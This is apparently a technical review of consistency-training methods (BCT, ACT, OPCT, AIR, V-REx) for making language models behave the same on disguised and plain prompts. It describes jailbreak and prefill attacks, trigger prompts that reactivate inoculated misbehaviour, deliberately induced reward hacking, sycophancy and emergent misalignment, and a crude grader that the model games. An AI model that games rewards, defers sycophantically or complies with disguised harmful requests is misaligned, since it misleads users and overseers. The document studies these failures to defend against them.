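Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares activations instead of text. They first tried copying activations by hand. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a clean question, recorded its activations, and pasted them in while the model processed the same question with a user's wrong suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. ACT trains the model to produce those activations itself:

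L(θ) = average over t and ℓ of ‖ h_θ(wrapped) − stop[ h_θ₀(clean) ] ‖²

Here h is the list of numbers the network holds for token t after layer ℓ, and θ₀ stands for the initial parameters. Training moves the wrapped activations toward the clean ones, which stay fixed for the whole run because they are computed with θ₀. A stop-gradient on the current model's activations would hold the target constant within one training step, but the target could still change between steps.

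Gautam and colleagues compute such a reference without storing a second model. They train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the original weights, and switch it off when the model processes the clean prompt.

ACT can only compare tokens that both prompts contain. When Irpan and colleagues applied the loss at every position, training went wrong, so they applied it only to the matching text at the end of the two prompts. A language model reads from left to right, so added text, such as a hint at the start, can change the activations only for shared tokens that come after it. In a prefill attack, the added text comes after the whole prompt, and Gautam and colleagues found that ACT had essentially nothing to train on. The attack raised one model's compliance by 52 percentage points before training and by 50 after ACT, but had no effect after BCT.

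### Scoring the student's own answers

BCT trains the student only on text that the initial model wrote. In use, the student continues its own text, and if its first few words already lean toward the user's opinion, it is in a situation that the saved answers may never have covered. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), the frozen-teacher method of Han and colleagues, trains on what the student actually writes. The teacher's score for each token of the student's answer enters the loss through

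δₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | earlier tokens, wrapped) − log π_T(yₜ | earlier tokens, clean)

A positive δ means the student assigned the token a higher probability than the teacher did, and training lowers the student's probability. A negative δ has the opposite effect.

Suppose an answer is a single choice between refusing and complying. The student complies with a disguised request 60% of the time, and the teacher complies with the plain version 5% of the time. When the student complies, δ is ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. When it refuses, δ is ln(0.40/0.95) = −0.87. The average over the student's answers is 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.4 × 0.87 = 1.14. This average is the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the student also complies 5% of the time.

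The teacher and the clean prompt stay fixed, but at every step the student writes new answers for the teacher to score. This makes OPCT slower than BCT, which can reuse its saved answers.

### Did the better side hold?

Irpan and colleagues tested five models on both sides. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and how accurately it answered MMLU questions without a suggestion.

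| Model | Avoids the suggested answer (before / ACT / BCT) | Accuracy without a suggestion (before / ACT / BCT) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7% | 61.0 / 58.6 / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0% | 76.9 / 77.7 / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0% | 65.9 / 66.5 / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5% | 81.4 / 83.3 / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2% | 90.3 / 87.8 / 89.1% |

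In the middle three rows, both methods leveled up the models, improving resistance by about 10 to 12 points while clean accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. But ACT lowered clean accuracy by about two and a half points on the smallest model and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than the margin of error. On Gemini, it improved resistance by only 0.7 points, less than it lost in clean accuracy. Irpan and colleagues also chose each method's learning rate partly based on clean accuracy, so learning rates chosen without regard to clean accuracy might have lowered it more.

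Han and colleagues tested OPCT on three other models. As mentioned earlier, sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on saved answers (BCT). Accuracy on questions without a suggestion was essentially unchanged. For a more direct check of the clean side, we can subtract the biased reasoning rate from the rate of sycophantic answers, which gives the rate at which a model picks the same wrong answer when nobody has suggested it. That rate averaged 5.7% before training, after BCT and after OPCT, so the gap narrowed only because the models got better on wrapped prompts.

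In one of their examples, the models were asked what raises the risk of lung cancer and told that "a leading expert" had chosen saturated fat. The untrained model and the fine-tuned one both recalled the study that pointed to the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but then deferred to the expert. The model trained with OPCT gave the correct answer.

Performance on clean prompts also held steady in most of Gautam and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy. They trained five models with four methods each, and MMLU accuracy without hints changed by between −1.5 and +1.6 points. The gains on wrapped prompts varied more. ACT cut the biased reasoning rate on new questions from 18–44% to about 2% or less, but BCT helped much less and made one model slightly worse. BCT had worked better for Chua and colleagues, cutting the rate on GPT-3.5 from 23% to 3%, perhaps partly because they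 used 10,000 training examples instead of 4,000. Training GPT-3.5 on clean prompts alone had also lowered the rate, to 16%.

The improvement also depends on where the hint appears. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. When they moved the hints to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers that hints had caused, and BCT made one of their two models follow the hints more than before.

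### Removing a trigger

Models that misbehave only when a particular prompt is present are a harder test of the clean side. Training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To contain this, developers can use inoculation prompting, where they add an instruction to every training example telling the model that it gives risky sports advice but is otherwise helpful and harmless. The model then tends to link the bad behavior to that instruction and behave well without it. But anyone who puts the instruction back can trigger the wider misbehavior.

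Gautam and colleagues used BCT to try to remove the trigger's effect from three inoculated models. They sampled 200 answers from each model without the trigger prompt, then added the trigger to the same questions and trained the model to give its earlier answers. On the sports data, the rate of misaligned answers with the trigger had ranged from 28.9% to 40.4% across the three models, and it fell to near zero after one pass through the new examples. The rate without the trigger was near zero before BCT and stayed there. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead removed only part of the effect, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

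The improvement carried over to other wordings. Gautam and Shah's *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* describes tests with 17 prompts, including paraphrases and indirect versions such as a request to talk like a sports professional and skip the disclaimers. For the models trained on sports advice, none of the paraphrases or indirect versions produced misaligned answers more than 3% of the time. A prompt that told the model it was malicious and evil still produced them 11% to 17% of the time, but it did so about 60% of the time in the original models, before any harmful training.

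This is good evidence that the clean side can stay clean, since a rate near zero had plenty of room to rise. But the main test used only eight questions, each asked several times, so it could have missed a small increase. It also didn't measure whether the models still followed legitimate instructions. A reader of the post asked whether the models might learn to ignore system instructions regardless of content, and the reply conceded that they might ignore instructions about giving harmful advice.

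### A fixed target doesn't fix the behavior

In practice, p and q depend on the same parameters, so training that raises q can also change p. One small training step of size η on the one-sided penalty changes p by about

η(p₀ − q) ∇p·∇q

while a step on the two-sided penalty changes it by about

η(p − q)(∇p·∇q − |∇p|²).

Fixing the target removes the term −|∇p|², the direct push to refuse fewer plain requests, and leaves only the side effect of moving q. Refusals of plain requests also become more common if the dot product is positive, perhaps because the model recognizes harmful intent in both requests, but less common if it is negative.

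Suppose the two gradients have equal, constant lengths and the cosine between them is −0.2. As q rises from 40% to 95%, p falls by a fifth as much, from 95% to 84%. The loss is then zero and training stops, even though the model now refuses plain requests less often. The drop in p doesn't affect the loss, because the loss compares q with the initial model's behavior, not with the current p.

Real models do lose abilities this way. Han and colleagues used a frozen teacher for their jailbreak training too, yet one model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 57.1% to 37.9%.

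### Holding clean behavior in place

The most direct remedy is to train on clean prompts too, with the initial model's answers as targets. In the refusal example, this adds a second penalty, ½(p − p₀)². Both penalties are zero only when p and q are both 95%, and training can reach that point as long as the two gradients don't lie along the same line. The second penalty has no effect at the start, when p equals p₀, and pulls p back toward p₀ only once p begins to drift.

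With written answers, the protection is less exact because a sampled answer is only a rough guide to the model's probabilities. As a control, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on clean prompts and its own answers, and its accuracy without hints fell from 62.9% to 61.1%. BCT lowered accuracy slightly less, to 61.5%, so the loss seems to come from training the model on its own samples, not from training the wrapped side to match the clean one.

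Developers can also penalize any departure from the initial model's probabilities on ordinary prompts. This uses the full probabilities instead of one sampled answer, but it can also hinder the change they want. Gautam and colleagues added such a penalty to a method that matches where the model directs its attention. The biased reasoning rate on new questions was 2.3% without the penalty, 10.2% with a small penalty and 27.9% with a large one. They had added it to fix incoherent answers, which turned out to come from an unrelated bug.

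Developers can also mix in ordinary data. Half of Chua and colleagues' training examples were general instructions that GPT-3.5 had answered itself. The model scored 8.35 out of 10 on an instruction-following test before training, 8.41 after BCT with these examples and 8.25 after BCT without them. Even when only 2,000 of 100,000 training examples came from BCT and the rest were ordinary data, biased reasoning caused by types of hints not used in training fell by 34%, compared with 37% in the main experiment.

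Differences in the scale of the losses may be one reason ordinary data did so little harm here, while the penalty did so much in Gautam and colleagues' work. Their attention loss was only around 0.01, so even a modest second term could outweigh it, whereas BCT and ordinary instructions use the same kind of loss.

Ordinary data can protect only the behavior it covers. In another experiment by Gautam and colleagues, a series of harmless biographical facts led a model to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler. The researchers trained the model to answer as it would without those facts, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions. One method, which matches activations inside part of each layer, stopped the model from adopting any persona. But when the facts described people such as Marie Curie or Nelson Mandela, this method lowered a grader's score for how well-intentioned the model's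 answers were from 90 to 60 out of 100. BCT, with the same mixture, raised the score from 90 to 100. The ordinary instructions hadn't included cases where the model is given biographical facts and already behaves well.

Limiting what training can change may also help. Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention parts of their models, to save memory, and a small LoRA adapter limits training in a similar way. Neither restriction rules out drift, since the model with the lower persona score was trained with an adapter.

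### A frozen teacher or one that updates

Freezing the teacher keeps it from learning the student's mistakes, but also from improving as the student does. Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from self-distillation used to teach skills, where a model with extra information in its prompt trains a copy of itself that lacks the information.

Letting the student act as its own teacher at every step works badly. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), accuracy on a box-pushing puzzle was 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a constantly updated one. On medical questions, the figures were 56.8% and 50.0%.

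The results for slower updates conflict. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher was stable but consistently did worse than a moving average of the student. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for a model trained to reason, updating the teacher by even 5% per step shortened the model's answers and hurt its performance more than keeping the teacher fixed. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the student becomes more confident, the updates make the teacher more confident too, and the teacher then trains the student to be even more so. At a rate of 5%, the initial parameters make up less than 8% of the teacher after only 50 updates.

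A compromise is to keep the teacher frozen but periodically replace it with a copy of the current student. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), this gave an average score of 72.94% on five benchmarks, compared with 71.88% for a teacher that stayed frozen throughout. The gain is small, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, notes that nobody has yet systematically compared rules for updating the teacher while holding its extra information constant.

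For safety training, the case for freezing the teacher is stronger than these results suggest. A student that is learning new skills may overtake a frozen teacher, which then limits its progress. But when the aim is to make a model refuse disguised requests as reliably as it already refuses plain ones, the initial model's behavior on plain requests is the goal, provided that behavior is good. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen teacher for a similar purpose. The teacher sees a harmful request in English, where the model's safeguards are strong, and the student sees it only in a language where they are weaker.

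Updating the teacher would also let the target drift as the model changes. In the example with a cosine of −0.2, a target that follows the current model's behavior on plain requests leaves the refusal rates for both plain and disguised requests at about 86%. With the frozen target, the model refuses 84% of plain requests and 95% of disguised ones. Updating therefore protects plain refusals slightly better, but leaves the refusal rate for disguised requests about nine points lower. Adding the second penalty, with its target frozen at the initial model's behavior, would bring both rates to 95%.

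## Do two-sided penalties make language models less safe in practice?

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who proved that a strong enough symmetric penalty can reward a model for getting worse where it was reliable (leveling down). They also trained versions of a language model with V-REx, with their own one-sided penalty, and without a penalty. The V-REx version handled fewer safety prompts correctly than the one trained without a penalty, but their results don't show that leveling down was the cause.

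### Anchors and open-ended prompts

The one-sided method, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), works with groups of prompts about the same underlying matter. The anchors are the prompts whose answers a simple rule can check, and the rest are open-ended. The penalty is

Ω(θ) = Σ (R_c − stop[R_anchor])²

where the sum runs over the open-ended prompts and R_c is the risk on prompt c, meaning the average reward with its sign reversed. For one open-ended prompt, the gradient is

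2(R_c − R_anchor) ∇R_c

The penalty's gradient has no ∇R_anchor term, so the penalty does not change the anchors directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors can still change through the shared parameters.

BCT and OPCT train a model toward the answers or probabilities of its initial version. AIR compares only scores, and its target isn't fixed. Ordinary training keeps rewarding correct answers on the anchors, so the score that the open-ended prompts have to match can rise.

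### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for 3,000 steps on a mix of three subjects. For safety, they rewrote harmful requests as anchors that demanded a strict, checkable format and as open-ended versions that used common jailbreak templates. For moral reasoning, they paired clear-cut scenarios with dilemmas that call for a justification. For math, they turned grade-school word problems into multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and treated the other versions as open-ended.

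The underlying training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model wrote three answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the three more likely. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B graded the open-ended answers on safety and moral reasoning. The researchers used a stronger grader, GPT-4.1, for the final tests.

Prompt accuracy is the share of all prompts that the model handles correctly, and group accuracy is the share of groups in which it handles every prompt correctly. The model trained without a penalty got 96.92% of the safety prompts right but only 71.15% of the groups.

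The table gives group accuracy. The first figure in each cell is for test prompts like those used in training. The second is for "out-of-distribution" prompts, which the researchers created with different models and procedures.

| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 71.15% / 13.73% | 34.31% / 14.71% | 64.60% / 40.71% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.40% / 8.82% | 7.15% / 3.68% | 60.71% / 42.48% |
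| GRPO with AIR | 84.62% / 60.78% | 59.85% / 47.79% | 63.72% / 61.06% |

On familiar safety prompts, V-REx cut group accuracy in half, while AIR raised it by 13 points. AIR's advantage was larger on unfamiliar prompts. The pattern was similar with a second training algorithm, GSPO, where group accuracy on familiar safety prompts was 70.19% without a penalty, 33.20% with V-REx and 98.08% with AIR.

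Wang and colleagues conclude that V-REx degraded the anchors to match the noisier open-ended prompts. They point to math, where V-REx did little damage. A program can check most math answers, so the supervision is about equally reliable for all versions of a problem. They argue that this leaves a smaller gap for the penalty to close.

### Did the anchors get worse?

Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the anchors alone before and after training, which would be the natural check. Both of their measures combine anchors with open-ended prompts. The V-REx model was wrong on 17.85% of familiar safety prompts. If at least that share of the prompts were open-ended, the model could have made all its errors on them and answered every anchor correctly.

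It is also unclear whether V-REx made the model worse or only kept it from improving as much. This table compares prompt accuracy on the familiar prompts with that of Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the publicly released chat version of the same model.

| Model | Safety | Moral reasoning | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 60.96% | 62.15% | 88.99% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 96.92% | 75.39% | 93.81% |
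| GRPO with V-REx | 82.15% | 58.20% | 93.02% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.46% | 85.51% | 93.64% |

The V-REx model was 21 points better than the public chat model on safety. It looks less safe only when compared with the models that learned more. On moral reasoning, it was four points worse than the chat model, but with GSPO the difference was less than a point. The chat model may not be the exact model that training started from, since Wang and colleagues identify their base model only as Qwen-2.5-14B.

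This also suggests another explanation for the math results. If V-REx mainly slows learning, it would do the least damage in math, where the model had the least left to learn. The chat model already got 89% of the math prompts right, and no method added more than six points.

If the test had 104 groups for safety, 137 for moral reasoning and 113 for math, every group accuracy on familiar prompts corresponds to a whole number of groups except the six V-REx scores. For example, 71.15% is 74 of the 104 safety groups, but the V-REx score of 35.40% would be 36.8. The V-REx scores could be averages over several runs, come from a different set of prompts, or contain mistakes.

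The V-REx scores on unfamiliar prompts are also consistent with two-sided penalties reducing safety, but the effect is smaller. On safety, the model got 9 of 102 groups right with V-REx and 14 without a penalty. Prompt accuracy on safety is somewhat stronger evidence. It fell from 73.04% to 62.25% with GRPO, but only from 70.59% to 67.16% with GSPO. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error, so some of these differences could be chance.

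### Was the penalty strong enough?

The theorem applies only when the penalty's weight, λ, is greater than 1 divided by the gap in risk. The reward in this experiment combines a format score with a content score and ranges from −2, for a bad answer in the wrong format, to 3.75, for the best answer in the right format. The gap therefore can't exceed 5.75, so with two contexts the threshold is at least 0.17.

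Wang and colleagues don't report V-REx's weight, but they used 0.0008 for AIR, which is less than 1/200 of that threshold. At that weight, V-REx would weaken the push to improve on the anchors by less than half a percent. GRPO rescales rewards before using them, which could lower the threshold several-fold, but not 200-fold.

If V-REx had a similar weight, the theorem as stated doesn't explain the damage. The same arithmetic doesn't explain AIR's success either. At a weight of 0.0008, AIR's penalty would strengthen the push on open-ended prompts by at most about 2%, yet group accuracy on unfamiliar safety prompts rose from 14% to 61%.

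Answer length might explain both. GRPO usually averages its loss over the tokens in an answer, while the AIR penalty uses the whole answer's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens. If the code follows both conventions, a 300-token answer raises the penalty's effective weight 300-fold, from 0.0008 to 0.24. A V-REx penalty written the same way could then pass the threshold. This is a guess about the code, since the published algorithm uses whole-answer probabilities for both the loss and the penalty.

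The penalty's weight could also matter. Wang and colleagues tried a range of weights for AIR and got the best results between about 0.0008 and 0.001. Accuracy fell when the weight was too large. They don't report a similar search for V-REx, so a smaller weight might have done less harm or even helped. Variance penalties can be sensitive to this choice. *RVPO* (2026) penalizes variance across several criteria for grading a language model's answers. Its scores on a medical benchmark went up and down as the weight increased, though there was only one training run per weight.

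### Noise as another explanation

Average rewards are noisy with only three answers per prompt. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) describes high-variance gradients as a general problem for training methods like GRPO, one that sampling more answers reduces.

Suppose a model answers two versions of a request equally well, earning a content score of 2.5 half the time and −1 the other half. The true gap is zero, but if we sample three answers to each version, their mean scores will differ by about 1.1 points on average. A penalty based on those means would count this chance difference as inconsistency and push down whichever version happened to score higher.

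AIR also estimates its gaps from three answers, so noise alone can't explain why only V-REx did badly. But AIR applies the noisy correction only to open-ended prompts, while V-REx also applies it to the anchors, which provide the most reliable training signal. A larger weight would also magnify the noise. Either effect could slow learning without any systematic pressure to make the model's good behavior worse.

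So the experiment is fairly good evidence that V-REx, as Wang and colleagues used it, was a poor choice for this kind of training. The theorem gives one plausible reason, and noise and an untuned weight are others.

### AIR can also push good behavior down

AIR's penalty is a squared difference, so it also applies when the model scores higher on an open-ended prompt than on the anchors. In that case R_c − R_anchor is negative, and the penalty pushes the open-ended score down toward the anchor's.

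Wang and colleagues intend this as a defense against graders that are easy to fool. Suppose a model's open-ended answers deserve a score of 1.5 but earn 2.5 because the grader rewards their style, while the anchors score 2.0. AIR pushes the inflated score down by half a point. The model could lower its score by giving up some of the stylistic tricks, without making its answers worse. But the penalty depends only on the total score, so the model could also keep the tricks and give worse answers.

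They tested this defense by replacing the grader for open-ended safety prompts with a deliberately crude rule, which gave full reward to any answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". They kept strict checking for the anchors. With or without AIR, the model learned to earn nearly the full reward. When a strict judge graded the answers, the model trained with AIR did much better than the one trained without it, which did badly.

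This result is encouraging, but exactly how AIR helped is unclear. An apology followed by bomb instructions gets the same crude reward as a real refusal, so a penalty based on that reward can't favor the refusal. Presumably AIR reduced the crude reward's influence on the shared parameters, which left the anchors with more. The researchers didn't run this test with V-REx, so the result doesn't show whether a two-sided penalty would have failed.

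The downward push does harm when the open-ended score is higher for a good reason. Suppose a model refuses 90% of disguised harmful requests but gets only 70% of the anchors right because it sometimes picks the wrong letter. If both kinds of prompt earn 2.5 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the averages are 2.15 and 1.45. AIR's penalty then favors fewer correct refusals, which is leveling down, because it lowers the open-ended score toward the worse anchor score.

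Mismatched scoring scales could have the same effect. In this experiment, an open-ended refusal earned 1.25 if it was only safe and 2.5 if it also offered constructive help. If a correct anchor answer earned only 1.25, AIR would discourage constructive refusals.

Applying the penalty only when the open-ended score is below the anchor's would prevent this, but it would also leave inflated scores uncorrected. AIR's downward push is therefore useful only if the anchors measure the desired behavior better than the open-ended grader does.

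### Other two-sided penalties

No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison between V-REx and AIR, but other researchers have trained models with related penalties, with results ranging from complete collapse to apparent success.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this collapse in a model that answers questions about medical images. The researchers first trained the model only on a symmetric penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases of the same question. It ended up giving the same answer to every question, rather than the correct answers they had hoped for. They then added a loss for incorrect answers, weighted equally with the penalty, which rewarded the model for distinguishing between questions.

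A milder failure appeared in guard models, which rate how safe another model's response is. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." 0.41. To fix such inconsistencies, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) trained six guard models to give every paraphrase of a response the same score, and compared different ways of choosing that score.

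Training on the average of the paraphrases' scores is close to a two-sided penalty, since high and low scores both move toward the middle. It often produced the fewest changes of verdict between paraphrases. Among responses that the larger models had rated borderline, 13.8% had at least one changed verdict, compared with 28.7% under the method Pinneri and Louizos recommend. But averaging also pushed scores upward, making the models more likely to rate any response as safe. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 0.7% of its original value for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones.

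The recommended method also moves all the scores to a common target, but it chooses the target according to how the scores are spread. It uses the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, and the 75th if a few look much less safe. Otherwise, it sets the target slightly below the middle. Accuracy rose by 2.8% for the larger models and 2.4% for the smaller ones, so a penalty that moves every version can still improve a model if the target is well chosen. When the target is the average, the failure looks more like a drift toward one uniform verdict than like leveling down in the strict sense.

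Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured a model's safety margin in each language as how much more probability it gives a safe answer than an unsafe one, averaged over tokens. They trained the model so that its margin in other languages would match the frozen initial model's margin in English, where it was largest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of harmful prompts fell from 31.9% to 6.0% on average across six languages, and from 14.6% to 2.2% in English.

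They then used the Bengali margin as the target, and the success rate in English rose to 35.6%. This penalty was one-sided, but it pulled the model toward a worse reference, which is the harmful half of what a two-sided penalty does. The rate in Bengali also rose, from 49.5% to 63.5%, so the training did more damage than just moving English toward Bengali's original level.

The best counterexample is also multilingual. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a consistency loss to ordinary safety training without holding any language fixed. For each prompt, they took the model's activations at the last token of every translation, scaled them to vectors of length 1, and stacked the vectors in a matrix. The loss was lower when the matrix's largest singular value was larger relative to the others. With ten languages, the singular values are all 1 if the vectors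 are at right angles to one another, but if the vectors are identical, the largest is √10 (about 3.16) and the rest are zero. Training therefore pulled the vectors for all the translations, including English, toward a shared direction.

A symmetric loss like this could have made the model less safe in English. Instead, Bu and colleagues report that safety in all the languages rose to about the level of English, with limited effect on general abilities. The ordinary safety training probably helped, because it kept rewarding good responses in one language. But V-REx was also combined with a reward for good answers, so that can't be the whole explanation.

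What the penalty compares may matter more. V-REx compares how well the model behaves, so behaving worse on the anchors directly reduces the penalty. The multilingual loss compares how the model represents a prompt before it answers. If the model represents a Swahili request for bomb instructions the same way as the English one, the refusal it learned in English can carry over. The model could also satisfy this loss by representing harmful and harmless prompts alike, but the safety training works against that because the two kinds of prompt call for different responses.

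## What if the behavior chosen as the reference is itself bad?

One-sided training copies the reference behavior whether it is good or bad. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose a bad reference when they used their model's less safe behavior in Bengali as the target for English. A developer can do the same by accident, because most consistency training takes its reference from the model itself, including its faults. Training has entrenched a fault if the model then shows it more often or more reliably.

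### Giving models a fault on purpose

Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for entrenchment in models whose faults they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults:

- **Sycophancy.** About 20 examples showed the model confirming a user's correct answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. The model then tended to confirm wrong answers too.
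- **Reward hacking**, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The training examples included code that passes the known tests without solving the problem.
- **Emergent misalignment**, in which narrowly harmful training examples lead to harmful behavior on unrelated subjects. The examples here gave subtly risky financial advice.
- **A spurious correlation.** In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance were always positive and the rest were negative, so the model learned to rely on that cue.

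This produced 108 faulty models. Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were ACT and BCT, which match a wrapped prompt to a clean one. In the other five, the model writes answers to new prompts and then trains on some of them:

- Self-confidence keeps whichever of three answers the model considers most probable per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
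- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with what the model says when asked to reason step by step or to use a structured format.
- Self-refinement keeps the model's revision of its own draft.
- Self-rewarding keeps an answer together with the score that the model gave it.

The table shows how often the models displayed each fault before consistency training, and the average change in percentage points. The last column covers all seven methods.

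| Fault | Rate before | Five self-labeling methods | ACT | BCT | Runs in which the fault declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% |

Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their tables add up to 682, apparently because the total includes 80 ACT and BCT runs while the tables list 160.

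The same training reduced two faults, had no clear effect on the third and usually failed to reduce the fourth. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. A sycophantic model almost always praises the user and agrees, while a reward-hacking model tries many different tricks. To check this, they compared how an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

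This is indirect evidence, since it compares two models instead of one model's behavior on different versions of a prompt. Results from the larger models are also a problem for the explanation. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which is plausible, but this kind of explanation can fit almost any result unless someone measures a fault's stability before training.

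### How broad was the rise in sycophancy?

Sycophancy rose by about four points on average under the five self-labeling methods, almost entirely because of one model. It rose by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, a base model (one not trained to follow instructions). Each of the five smaller models contributed about the same number of runs, so the other four must have averaged a rise of less than half a point.

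In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, the average change was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning, which for this model included training on human preferences, protects against the effect. That may be right, but the other three models also averaged close to zero, and two of them appear to be base models, so the original Llama may be unusual.

The 25% figure counts only the runs in which sycophancy fell, so a run with no change counts against the method. Some of the faulty models may have already confirmed nearly every wrong answer, which would have left them little room to get worse.

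ACT and BCT had larger effects, but they may also have damaged the models. Models trained with them scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. A model that can no longer solve problems may stop hacking rewards for that reason alone. It may also be worse at noticing that a user's arithmetic is wrong. However, the paper's MMLU scores conflict. The runs with self-labeling methods average about 52% in one table and 37% in another, where several models are near chance. If the second table is right, ACT and BCT may not have caused the low scores.

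### Does choosing the best answer choose the bad ones?

Several of the self-labeling methods generate a few answers, score them and train on the winner. Africa and Mani proved a condition for when this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If the model writes k independent answers and the method keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that the chosen answer shows the fault is

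E[ η(highest of k scores) ]

compared with E[η(one score)] for an answer taken at random. The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. So if η never falls as the score rises, selection makes the fault more common or leaves it unchanged, and a larger k can only strengthen the effect. If η never rises, selection makes the fault less common or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the share of sycophantic answers rises steadily from 40% among the lowest-scoring answers to 60% among the highest. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers ranks, on average, three quarters of the way up, so it is sycophantic 55% of the time. For the highest-scoring of 16, the figure is about 59%.

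The measured curves were much flatter. In one example, the share of reward-hacking answers ranged from 47% to 56% across ten groups ranked by score, and most of the other curves varied by less than ten points. If a nine-point difference were spread evenly along the ranking, choosing the best of three answers would change the rate by about two points. Diverse decoding, which chooses from three answers, changed reward hacking by 27.7 points on average in the smaller models.

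Africa and Mani mention one exception, reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 8B Llama, which they connect with the rise in reward hacking at 70 billion parameters. But the 8B model's top-scoring answers were less likely to be hacks, so their condition predicts a decline. Reward hacking did decline there, by 14.9 points, but the curve varied by only about seven points and can't account for that drop.

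### What happened without selection

If selection isn't responsible, the effects should appear without it. Africa and Mani first reduced k to 1, so that there was nothing to choose between. In the 8B Llama model with reward hacking, a single answer worked about as well as several, and sometimes better. Self-rewarding reduced the fault by 22% with one answer and not at all with eight. (These are probably relative changes, because a companion table reports a drop of 39 from a starting rate of 22.78%.)

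Africa and Mani also ran a simpler control on four models. Each model wrote its single most likely answer to every prompt and trained on all of them, without scoring or filtering. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8, similar to the reductions from several of the consistency methods. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency therefore seems to come from fine-tuning a model on its own answers. Africa and Mani attribute this benefit to a "distributional shift", meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model normally writes.

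Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points in this control but rose by an average of 4.1 points across the five methods. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selection specifically increase sycophancy, but the evidence is thin. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control when they compared matching runs, and that result (p = 0.042) would not remain significant after correcting for testing several methods. The control also generated answers differently from most of the methods. The largest rise, 7.8 points, came from self-refinement, which doesn't choose between candidates. The curves for sycophancy were also flat, so if selection does increase sycophancy, it doesn't do so by picking the more sycophantic answers.

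The control's results also fit poorly with the simplest account of confirmation bias, in which a model that gives a bad answer 78% of the time trains itself toward 100%. Bad answers did not become more common on average. One possible reason is that the models were already sycophantic every time on most prompts and almost never on the rest, which would leave little for this process to amplify.

Another experiment used an independent reward model, which scores answers by how good they seem, to choose the training examples. Companies commonly select training data this way. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but it rose by just 1.5 points on average.

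### A rise in harmful compliance

Africa and Mani also tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests scored from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more harmful help. The faulty models averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

An increase this regular is unlikely to be due to chance, but consistency may not have caused it. Many kinds of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and Africa and Mani don't report StrongREJECT scores for their control without selection. If that control's score also rose to about 0.11, fine-tuning on self-generated answers in general would explain the increase.

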